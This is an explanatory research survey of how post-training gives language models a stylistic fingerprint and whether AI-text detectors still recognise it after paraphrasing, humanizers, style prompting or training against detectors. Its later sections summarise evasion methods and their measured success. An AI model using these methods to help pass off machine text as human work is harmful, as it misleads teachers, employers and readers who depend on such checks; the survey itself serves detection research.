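# Whether the stylistic fingerprints of post-training survive deliberate evasion

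## Post-training, writing style and how detectors read it

A large language model generates text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The models most people use, such as ChatGPT, have also gone through post-training, which turns them into assistants and gives their prose regular habits of wording, grammar and layout. These habits form a stylistic fingerprint that distinguishes one source of text from others, and both software and experienced readers can detect it. Schools and universities use detection software to check assignments, and companies sell tools that disguise machine text to evade it. Researchers disagree about how much of the fingerprint remains after someone has tried to remove it.

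### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training is the later work that turns a base model into an assistant.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then moves on to an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. The result reads like a fragment of a web page. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama base model, restates the prompt in a full sentence,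 "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", then adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

Most of this happens in two stages of post-training, instruction tuning and preference optimization. In instruction tuning, developers show the model example requests with good answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but every example is now a request and a reply, so the model learns that format. In preference optimization, raters compare several answers to the same request. Under the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answer a rater would prefer, then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. Lambert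 points out that instruction tuning corrects the model token by token, whereas preference optimization judges whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid. Lambert attributes style largely to preference optimization, where the model picks up raters' tastes, including a liking for headings and lists.

The pattern goes back to InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it with written demonstrations, then rankings, then reinforcement learning. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, so a small amount of extra training can change a model's writing style a great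 deal. Newer methods use much more extra training and add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### What stylometry measures

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to identify an author. Its older methods measure features that writers seldom think about, such as function words ("the", "of", "while"), favourite grammatical constructions, sentence length and punctuation. Researchers usually leave out nouns and other topic words, because otherwise two people writing about the same subject could look like one author. In the best-known success, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace settled the authorship of twelve disputed *Federalist Papers* in the 1960s, largely from how often small words like "upon" appeared.

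In 1901 a scholar tried to distinguish the playwright John Fletcher's writing from that of his collaborator Philip Massinger by Fletcher's frequent use of "'em". The attempt failed because the editor of the Massinger edition had changed every "'em" to "them", accidentally removing the evidence. Authorship obfuscation is the practice of deliberately changing a text's style to defeat stylometry while keeping its meaning.

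McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints*, found that simple classifiers using short word sequences and parts of speech detect machine text well, because each model uses certain words and grammatical forms slightly more or less often than other writers do. *SurfacePrint* (2026) treats typography as a fingerprint too, but it presents its detector as a lightweight heuristic, and typography is among the easiest things in a text to change.

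Detection means deciding whether a machine or a person wrote a text, while attribution means deciding which model or person wrote it. McGovern and colleagues found that a detector trained on one model's text easily recognises other models of the same family but does poorly on unrelated ones, so a fingerprint can be specific to a model family rather than shared by all machine text. Hiding which model wrote a text also doesn't necessarily hide that a machine wrote it. A student who runs a ChatGPT essay through another company's model may hide ChatGPT's part in it and still hand in something that reads as machine-written.

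### Three kinds of detector

A zero-shot detector scores how predictable a text is to a language model, and needs no labelled examples. Binoculars, from Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, is a standard one. It starts from the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. One can therefore run a model over a finished text and record the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. For a text of L tokens, the log-perplexity is the average

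log PPL = −(1/L) Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it).

Models tend to produce likely tokens and people less likely ones, so low perplexity points to a machine.

The trouble is that the detector has the text but not the prompt. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a perplexity well above the average for human and machine text alike, because without the request the combination of words looks very odd. Binoculars corrects for this with a second, closely related model, which runs over the same text and makes its own predictions for each next token. The cross-perplexity (X-PPL) measures how improbable those predictions are, on average, under the first model. It estimates how unpredictable the text would be if a machine were choosing the words, and the final score is the ratio

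B = log PPL / log X-PPL.

Binoculars classifies a text as machine-made if it scores below 0.901; the capybara paragraph scores 0.73. In tests by Hans and colleagues, it caught over 90% of ChatGPT samples while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000, although its makers used no ChatGPT text to build it. Because it measures only how predictable the wording is, a rewrite with less predictable wording raises the score towards "human", whether or not the result sounds like a person.

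A supervised detector is a classifier trained on labelled human and machine text. The developers of the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram collect the human writing and use language models to generate the machine text. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes pairing human texts with "mirrors", machine texts that closely match their content, so that the classifier can't tell the two apart by topic. After a first round of training, Pangram's developers run the classifier on a large pool of human writing, make mirrors of the texts it wrongly flags, and train it again with these pairs, because most ordinary examples are too easy for it to learn more from. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, also remove accidental giveaways such as formatting, and add paraphrased machine text and the output of humanizers (tools that rewrite machine text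 so that detectors take it for human). On five kinds of writing, GPTZero caught more than 97% of undisguised machine text from four late-2025 models and wrongly flagged under 1% of the human texts.

Such a classifier learns its own features, so it takes experiments to find out what they are. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings and kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones; GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The researchers had screened out garbled base-model output, which may have lowered the base models' rates a little, but screening is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Since machines wrote all of the continuations, the two detectors seem to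 respond mostly to the style that post-training adds.

A style-embedding detector borrows more directly from stylometry. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, trained a neural network on Reddit comments by five million people. The network turns a document into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training pulls together the vectors of texts that one person wrote at different times and pushes apart those of different people. The basic version needs no machine text for this training. To test a document, the researchers take a few samples known to come from a particular model, compute one vector for the samples and another for the document, and measure the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. High similarity suggests a common source. The same method can attribute a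 document to a model by comparing it with samples from several models and choosing the closest.

This design has two drawbacks. It requires existing samples from the suspected source, and style is hard to separate from subject, a problem that *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) tries to solve. If an author writes only about cricket, for example, the network may learn to recognise cricket instead of the author's style. The usual remedy is to train on pairs of texts by the same author on different topics, and by different authors on the same topic.

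### Error rates, and why a good average can mislead

All three kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold past which a text counts as machine-made. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts the detector then flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of machine texts it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both. A true-positive rate therefore means little without the corresponding false-positive rate, since a detector could catch every machine text by flagging everything.

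Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, follow the common practice of fixing the false-positive rate at 1%. They score a set of human texts, set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores for half of them, and measure errors on the other half.

The other common figure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine text above a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors, but it is a poor guide to how a detector will perform at the threshold someone actually uses. The invented scores below, for 100 human and 100 machine texts, show how the two figures can give conflicting results.

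| Score | Detector A: human texts | Detector A: machine texts | Detector B: human texts | Detector B: machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 65 |
| 60–89 | 9 | 65 | 29 | 5 |
| 30–59 | 30 | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| 0–29 | 60 | 10 | 35 | 20 |

If two texts in the same band count as a tie, worth half, detector A has an AUROC of 0.86 and detector B has 0.78. At a threshold of 90, each detector wrongly flags one human text in a hundred, but A catches 10 machine texts while B catches 65. A's higher AUROC comes from its results at lower thresholds. At a threshold of 60, it catches 75 machine texts but wrongly flags ten human texts in a hundred.

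A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most machine text at a low false-positive rate. On unaltered text, Shill and Nandi found that RADAR, a supervised detector, had the highest AUROC of the nine they tested, 0.874, but caught only 24% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Binoculars, with an AUROC of 0.854, caught 74% at the same rate. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught under 20% on one task, and argues for making the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate the standard measure.

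Detectors need a low false positive rate because a false accusation can harm a student or job applicant, and some writers are much more likely than average to be wrongly flagged. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Liang and colleagues that commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers. A flag is also weaker evidence when machine text is rare among the texts being tested.

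### Routes of evasion, and what "survive" can mean

There are three main ways to evade detection. In paraphrasing, a person, another model or a humanizer rewrites the finished text. In style prompting, the user asks the model for a different voice or gives it someone's writing to copy. Fine-tuning trains the model further to produce text that sounds human or that a detector scores as human.

When a paper reports that a fingerprint survives one of these evasion attempts, "survives" can mean different things. Detection may only stay above chance, with an AUROC above 0.5. It may stay usable, catching a fair share of machine texts at a low false-positive rate. Or the fingerprint may reappear when several documents from the same source are pooled and judged together, though no single document is enough to identify the source.

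Suppose that after evasion, machine texts score on average half a standard deviation above human ones, and that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. The AUROC is about 0.64, which is above chance, but at a 1% false-positive rate the detector catches only about 3 machine texts in 100, which makes it useless for judging a single essay. Averaging the scores of 25 texts from each source shrinks the random variation fivefold, and the detector then catches 57 machine sources in 100 at the same false-positive rate. With 100 texts from each, it catches nearly all of them. These figures assume that scores vary independently from text to text and that each source is wholly human or wholly machine. Researchers could therefore correctly report that the fingerprint survived or that it did not, depending on which measure they used and how many texts they averaged.

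In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) find that existing evasion methods defeat other detectors but leave a style that a style-embedding detector can still recognise. They also describe a stronger attack of their own, which imitates particular human authors well enough to pass one text at a time but not when a detector pools enough texts. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that current detectors track traces of instruction tuning more than anything common to all machine text. If they are right, the fingerprint can be removed, because a rewriter that stays close to a base model leaves few such traces.

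## What post-training does to a model's style

All sides of the dispute accept that post-training measurably changes how a model writes, and the argument that detectors mostly recognise traces of instruction tuning depends on this. Researchers know less about which part of post-training causes the change and how much of the stylistic fingerprint comes from elsewhere. This matters for evasion because different training might remove a habit that came from raters' tastes but leave traces of pretraining.

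### The habits themselves

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) summarises a study in which Reinhart and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, the first 500 words of a human text and asked for the next 500 in the same style. They counted 66 features of grammar and rhetoric from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses (the end of "the plane crashed, killing everyone on board") two to five times as often as the human writers. They used nominalizations, which turn a verb or adjective into a noun ("the implementation of the plan"), one and a half to two times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. A classifier choosing among the six models and the human writers identified the source of a text correctly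 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing.

Model prose is also less personal. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants who wrote essays with a language model used about half as many pronouns as those who worked alone, along with 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when the researchers asked models for minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31% to 56% and adjectives rose by 40% to 87%. People revising essays rarely changed the share of any word class by more than 5%.

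Models also tend to repeat themselves. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times in its machine texts and 870 times in its human ones. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compares reviews of scientific papers by 12 models with reviews by people. The human reviews averaged 155 words, and the models' averages ran from 194 to 516. Distinct words made up 73% of a human review and 57% to 70% of a machine one, though part of that gap comes from length, since any writer repeats more words in a longer text. The models also differed a good deal from one another. A standard readability formula put the human reviews at a US school grade of 13.1, Claude Haiku 4.5's at 13.7 and Llama 3.3 70B's at 25.4.

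People also pack information more or less densely depending on the reader they expect. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's writing varies between kinds of text in a different way from human writing, and that prompting only slightly narrowed some of the differences.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

Comparing post-trained models with people can't show that post-training caused the differences in style, because the base model might have written the same way. Reinhart and colleagues found that the Llama base models continued human texts more convincingly than the instruction-tuned versions did.

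Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested this more thoroughly in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They used Biber's method, which groups features that tend to occur together into broader dimensions of style. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, both mark narrative. The researchers gave each model the first 500 words of human texts in English and Czech to continue, then compared each continuation with what the author wrote next.

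An author's style also drifts from one half of a text to the other, so the benchmark measures a model's drift against the author's. For each dimension d the score is

b_d = (average difference between the author's continuation and the model's) / (standard error of the difference between the author's two halves),

and the overall score is the length of the vector of these values, B = √(b₁² + b₂² + …). A low B means that the model has stayed close to the author's style.

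In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts. Its average shift was about as large as the shift between two halves of the same human text. davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also did well. Most of the other models shifted in the same directions, from a conversational, involved style towards an informational one, and from words that depend on the situation ("here", "yesterday") towards explicit references. One of the test texts is a memoir about the writer's habit of saying "hope so". Llama's base version continued it in the same hesitant voice, while GPT-4.5 described hope as "brave, grounding, life-giving". Milička and colleagues also compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version that continues text. The shifts were largest in fiction, while press and academic prose hardly changed.

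The comparison could not be made in Czech because neither davinci-002 nor Llama could write usable Czech. The best Czech score, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, about as bad as the worst scores in English. The benchmark's finding that base models write more like people therefore applies only to English.

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared two generations of models on news writing. The older group consisted of base models from 2023 (Llama, Falcon and Mistral) and the newer one of post-trained models (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and a later Mistral). Each model wrote opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles from the headline and the first three words. The researchers then ran all the sentences through a hand-built computer grammar of English, which labels every construction and every word with a detailed grammatical type, and measured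 variety with the Shannon index,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of type i. The index rises when a text uses more types and uses them more evenly.

The journalists' writing was about as varied in 2025 as in 2023. The older models already used a narrower range of constructions than the journalists, and the newer models' range was narrower still. The older models used a wider range of word types than the journalists, but the newer models used a narrower one. Sentence length changed most visibly. About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, as did 35% to 39% of the older models', but only 1% to 4% of the newer models'. The newer models also favoured the participial clauses that Reinhart and colleagues had found.

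This is weaker evidence about post-training than it looks, since the two groups also differ in age, size, training data and prompts. The base models continued a text, while the post-trained ones were told to write as a professional journalist, in a single paragraph of two or three sentences, an instruction that may itself discourage short sentences. Size, at least, doesn't explain the change, because the two Mistral models both have 7 billion parameters and the share of short sentences fell from 38% in the older one to 4% in the newer.

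Base models also have stylistic habits of their own. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, an earlier study, found that the 2023 base models used fewer nouns and adjectives than journalists and more pronouns. Post-trained models differ from human writers in the opposite way. If that holds beyond news and essays, post-training replaces a base model's habits with different ones. That would also help explain why commercial detectors, which are trained mainly on the output of post-trained models, flag so little base-model text.

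### How raters' preferences could produce the habits

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for the origin of ChatGPT's best-known words. They identified 21, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT overused when it wrote abstracts and whose use in biomedical abstracts had surged between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. The words were far rarer in preprint abstracts, news text and Wikipedia, which makes ordinary training data an unlikely source. They also weren't especially common in any regional variety of English, although one would expect them to be if raters in countries such as Nigeria had passed on their own usage. Human feedback remained a candidate, but a first experiment with 201 participants in India was inconclusive. The participants tended to reject abstracts that opened with "delve", perhaps because they already associated the word with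 chatbots.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared a base model with its post-trained version. They gave both versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020, asked for continuations, and counted how often each word appeared in the two sets of more than two million words each. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The increase for "nuanced" is less reliable, because 0.6 per million amounts to one or two uses in the whole base-model set. A few words, such as "radar", appeared overused only because some abstracts were about radar. The overall pattern is still strong, since the post-trained model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did.

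Juzek and Ward then imitated the rating process. They had the post-trained Llama write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts and threw out any that contained notorious words like "delve". For 30 abstracts they picked two versions of similar length, one with many words from their list and one with few. They asked 400 participants which version they preferred, recruiting them from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. They excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 judgements, participants chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

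That is a small margin, and it wasn't uniform. In pairs where the richer version contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the other pairs. The versions may also have differed in ways that the researchers didn't measure. But a small margin can be enough, as the usual mathematics of preference optimization shows. A reward model treats the difference between two answers' scores as the log-odds that a rater will prefer one of them, so a split of 52.4% to 47.6% corresponds to a difference of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. RLHF then raises the expected reward r while penalising the model for moving away from its instruction-tuned starting point π₀. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that does best under this objective gives each answer a probability

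π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β).

With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.096 multiplies the odds of the richer wording over the plainer one by about 2.6. With β at 0.02, it multiplies them by about 120. Real training stops well short of this optimum and reward models are noisy, so these figures only illustrate how optimization can turn a preference that raters barely notice into a conspicuous habit. DPO aims at the same optimum by a different method.

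Explanations for why raters might prefer such words are still speculative. Juzek and Ward suggest that people skimming unfamiliar text under time pressure may take certain words as a sign of quality. They also note that most of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT and that raters tend to be young, so models may partly be speeding up ordinary language change.

### Instruction tuning or preference optimization?

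Juzek and Ward attribute the change to human feedback, but the Llama model they tested had gone through both instruction tuning and DPO, and their comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, separated instruction tuning from human feedback by comparing a base model, Llama-7B, with an instruction-tuned version and a version that had also gone through RLHF. They tested the models on following general instructions and answering technical questions from Stack Exchange.

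On the instruction task, each stage made the answers longer and, according to an automatic judge, better. Asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model replied in one short sentence. The instruction-tuned model also discussed acidity and compost, and the RLHF model went on to watering and sunlight. The share of distinct word sequences in the answers, a measure of variety, fell from 0.42 to 0.24 after instruction tuning and to 0.18 after RLHF. Xu and Zubiaga then ran two detectors on the answers, GPTZero and the zero-shot Fast-DetectGPT. The table gives the AUROC for each.

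| Task and detector | Base model | After instruction tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Technical questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Technical questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the instruction task, instruction tuning and RLHF each made the text easier to detect, by about the same amount. On technical questions, text was harder to detect after RLHF than after instruction tuning alone. Xu and Zubiaga's summary that RLHF tends to make text more detectable therefore fits only one of their two tasks. Each test used 100 human and 100 machine texts, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Longer answers also account for part of the rise in detectability on the instruction task, because both detectors did better on them.

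The difference in training data between the two tasks may matter more than the training method. For the technical questions, people had written the example answers and other users had voted on them. For the instruction task, an earlier OpenAI model had written the examples, and language models had replaced the human raters. Xu and Zubiaga suggest that exposure to so much machine text may have taught the model its detectable features. If so, the fingerprint on that task came partly from another model's prose and had little to do with human taste. But the technical answers also contained code, which GPTZero probably handles badly, so the experiment can't settle whether the machine text was responsible.

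Post-training changes the predictability of some models' text very little. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 models the opening of a published short story, had each write the next sentence, and compared that sentence's log-perplexity with that of the author's own. Under a base model, the human sentence typically had a little over twice the log-perplexity of the model's. Instruction tuning usually widened the gap, but by very different amounts across models. The table shows the median ratio of human to model log-perplexity on stories from *The New Yorker*.

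| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 |

Sui argues that the narrowing of style results from how developers choose to train, since Llama and Mistral largely avoided it. One weakness of the measurement is that each model scored its own sentences. A post-trained model concentrates its probability on fewer options, so it is bound to score its own output as predictable. When Sui had an independent model score the output of four instruction-tuned models, the ratios dropped to between 1.02 and 1.16. Sui didn't rescore any base models this way, so it is unknown how much of the widening would remain.

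Sui relies more on a second measure, which subtracts how predictable a sentence is on its own to capture how closely it follows from the story so far. By that measure, the models' sentences followed more closely from the story than the human authors' did, even under the independent scorer. But on the *New Yorker* stories, instruction tuning widened this gap in only seven of eleven pairs of models, narrowed it in three and left one unchanged. The effect of post-training on predictability is less uniform than its effect on vocabulary. For example, post-training barely changed the 8B Llama model's predictability, but it changed how often the smaller Llama model that Juzek and Ward tested used hundreds of words.

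### Other possible sources of the habits

A model may be trained on machine-written text even before post-training. Recent base models have probably been trained on a good deal of chatbot prose from the web, which is why Milička and colleagues value davinci-002 as an uncontaminated sample. Yet the base version of Llama 3.1, which is newer, matched human style better than davinci-002 did, so any chatbot text in its training data wasn't enough to give it an assistant's style. Machine text probably has more influence during post-training, when developers often train one model on another's answers. Sui suggests that this practice, known as distillation, may explain why the Gemma models showed some of the widest gaps.

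Some of what readers take to be a model's own style comes from the prompt. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo twice, once with a short request to continue the text and once with the long system prompt that OpenAI gave ChatGPT. With the system prompt, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short request. Since base models need no instructions and post-trained ones usually do, most comparisons of the two mix the effect of training with the effect of the prompt.

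Decoding settings, which govern how a model picks each token from its predictions, seem to matter less. The main one is temperature. At 0 the model always picks the likeliest token, and at 1 it samples according to its predicted probabilities. Milička and colleagues found that the same model usually had much the same style at both settings. One exception was the text-continuing version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was among the better imitators of human style at temperature 1 but second to last at 0. Sui sampled at temperature 1 and let the models choose even very unlikely tokens, so restrictive settings can't have caused the predictability gap in those stories.

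### Traces that come from training details

A model's fingerprint also contains traces that don't come from raters. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, looked for them mainly in base models, where developers make fewer choices that could affect style. They had six public base models of similar size continue the openings of web pages, then trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each text. It was right 85% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Some of the clues came from data preparation, such as the "##" that marks a heading in Mistral's output.

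Suzuki and colleagues then trained their own models and removed the differences one at a time. With three models of different sizes trained on the same data, the classifier was right 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. With three models identical except for the random seed, which sets both the starting weights and the order of the training data, it was right 46.1% of the time. When only the starting weights differed, it was still right 39.9% of the time. The researchers call these unintended traces natural fingerprints.

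The traces carry over into post-training. Suzuki and colleagues instruction-tuned three copies of one base model on the same examples in a different order, and the classifier could still tell them apart 40.3% of the time. It scored 40.8% on three different base models tuned on the same examples in the same order. These signals are weak for a single text, and the classifier needed up to a million samples from each model to learn them. They also faded as base training continued from 10 billion to a trillion tokens, because models trained on the same data became more alike. Commercial models are rarely trained on the same data, so the much stronger differences between the six public models are a better guide to how commercial models differ in practice.

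It is unclear how much models from the same developer share a fingerprint. McGovern and colleagues found that ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model had very similar fingerprints, but in the benchmark by Milička and colleagues, models from the same company usually did not group together. The first study measured word and grammar frequencies, while the second measured six broad dimensions of style. McGovern and colleagues also found that the older OpenAI model's fingerprint changed between collections of text, so a model's essays may be a poor guide to the style of its news reports.

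## The case that the fingerprint survives evasion

Post-training changes a model's vocabulary, grammar and sentence length together, and accidents of training add fainter traces. This breadth is the main reason to expect the fingerprint to survive. Any one detector measures only some of these habits, so someone who rewrites a text until it passes a particular detector has little reason to change the rest. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synergizing Stylometrics with Semantics*, call the persistence of a model's habits "style inertia", and use features of vocabulary, syntax and structure to help attribute texts to six families of models.

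### Why "write like a human" is a poor target

An evader who tries to change everything at once has to decide what the text should become. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that avoiding a generic "machine" signal is an ill-posed problem, because each person writes differently. One Reddit user types in lower case and drops apostrophes while another writes full sentences with semicolons, and no text resembles both. On this argument, an evader has to imitate a particular person, since "human" doesn't specify a style.

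To train a model against a detector, researchers usually have the model write two answers to the same request, score both with the detector, and use DPO to move the model towards the answer with the more human score. Both answers are the model's own, so the training mostly reinforces whichever of its existing habits the detector misses. Rivera Soto and colleagues give an example from a Reddit discussion of *Game of Thrones*. Mistral 7B, a small open model, began its reply "I know, right? The suspense was killing me!" After training against the zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT, it produced a run of clipped phrases ending "A testament to George R.R. Martin's captivating narrative." The perplexity had risen from 19 to 67, which a detector that measures predictability scores as more human, but few Reddit users write that way.

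Machine texts also cluster together in a style space, while human texts spread out. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* describes a detector that learns the centre of the machine cluster and classifies any text far from it as human. On text from models absent from its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.93 for a conventional supervised detector. On unfamiliar subject areas, it reached 0.91, against 0.95 for the supervised detector.

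This argument has a gap. If a detector measures distance from machine writing, an evader only has to move far enough away in any direction, without matching a particular person's style. The lack of a human target explains why rewritten text often doesn't sound like any particular person, but whether it still resembles its source has to be tested.

Some evidence suggests that evasion depends on which author the rewrite imitates. *Who Can You Hide Behind?* (Ameen, Rafat and Islam, 2026) had Google's Gemini rewrite 991 machine-written answers to everyday questions, each time with a writing sample from one of 55 named authors. The median score on QuillBot's commercial detector fell from 100% to 0%, but scores varied widely by author. Every rewrite in the style of the novelist Haruki Murakami scored 0%, while those in the style of the journalist Fareed Zakaria averaged 61%. Ameen and colleagues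 suspect that the detector mistakes measured, explanatory prose for machine writing, even when a person wrote it. The study can't confirm this because the instructions changed partway through, some rewrites copied phrases from the samples, and the rewrites were about four times as long as the originals. It also didn't test rewrites that were simply told to sound human. A different kind of detector might give different results.

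### Testing existing attacks against a style detector

Rivera Soto and colleagues ran that kind of comparison in the first experiment of their 2026 paper. Their style detector comes from their 2024 paper and uses a network that learned to group Reddit comments by author. To tell millions of people apart, the network has to pick up finer differences than whether a comment is formal or casual. Its training used neither machine text nor another detector's scores, so its features are unlikely to be the ones that evasion tools are built to change.

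For the test, the researchers took 100 texts the model produced before any attack and combined them into one reference vector. They scored each new text by the cosine similarity between its vector and this reference. They deliberately used only pre-attack texts. If an attack had really changed the model's style, its output would no longer resemble those texts, and the detector would fail.

They tried two groups of attacks. In the first, they used DPO to train three instruction-tuned open models, two from Mistral and one from Qwen, against Fast-DetectGPT or against the style detector itself. In the second, they generated Reddit comments with Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and applied five existing methods of disguise:

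- DIPPER, a paraphrasing model whose developers built it to evade detectors.
- TinyStyler, a small model for transferring a text into another person's style.
- A plain paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini.
- A rewrite by GPT-4o-mini in the style of a particular author, with samples of that author's writing.
- OUTFOX, which shows a model example texts along with a detector's verdicts on them, so that it can write around the detector. Here the verdicts came from the style detector.

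The table gives the AUROC of four detectors. The semantic detector is a control that compares texts by meaning.

| Attack | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Semantic detector | Style detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Training against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Training against the style detector | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Before rewriting | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
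| OUTFOX | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| TinyStyler | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Author's style, by GPT-4o-mini | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Average over the seven attacks | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

Training against Fast-DetectGPT lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35. The evasion carried over to Binoculars, which also measures predictability, but the style detector's AUROC barely changed. An AUROC of 0.35 is worse than guessing because the training had pushed the machine texts past human writing on the measure it targeted, so Fast-DetectGPT now tended to rate them as more human than real human texts. Anyone who knew this could reverse the score and get back to 0.65.

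Training against the style detector lowered its AUROC by only 0.01. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that the fingerprint survives, because the attack targeted the features in question. But this shows only that one training method failed. Later in the same paper, the researchers get single texts past the style detector with their own rewriter, which imitates particular people.

Paraphrasing the comments with GPT-4o-mini made them slightly easier for the style detector to recognise, perhaps because the model added its own post-trained habits. DIPPER and TinyStyler weakened the style detector, but both made the text easier for the zero-shot detectors to catch. TinyStyler lowered the style detector's score to 0.87 and raised Binoculars' score from 0.79 to 0.92. Rivera Soto and colleagues read this as a trade-off in which existing tools can disturb a text's style or keep its statistics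 inconspicuous, but not both. A defender who ran both kinds of detector would have a fair chance against every attack in the table.

AUROC makes these results look better than they are for deciding whether to accuse a writer over one text. If human and machine scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 would catch about 56% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.87 would catch about 23%. Real scores may not follow such curves, but the drop from 0.98 to 0.87 is probably much larger in practice than it looks.

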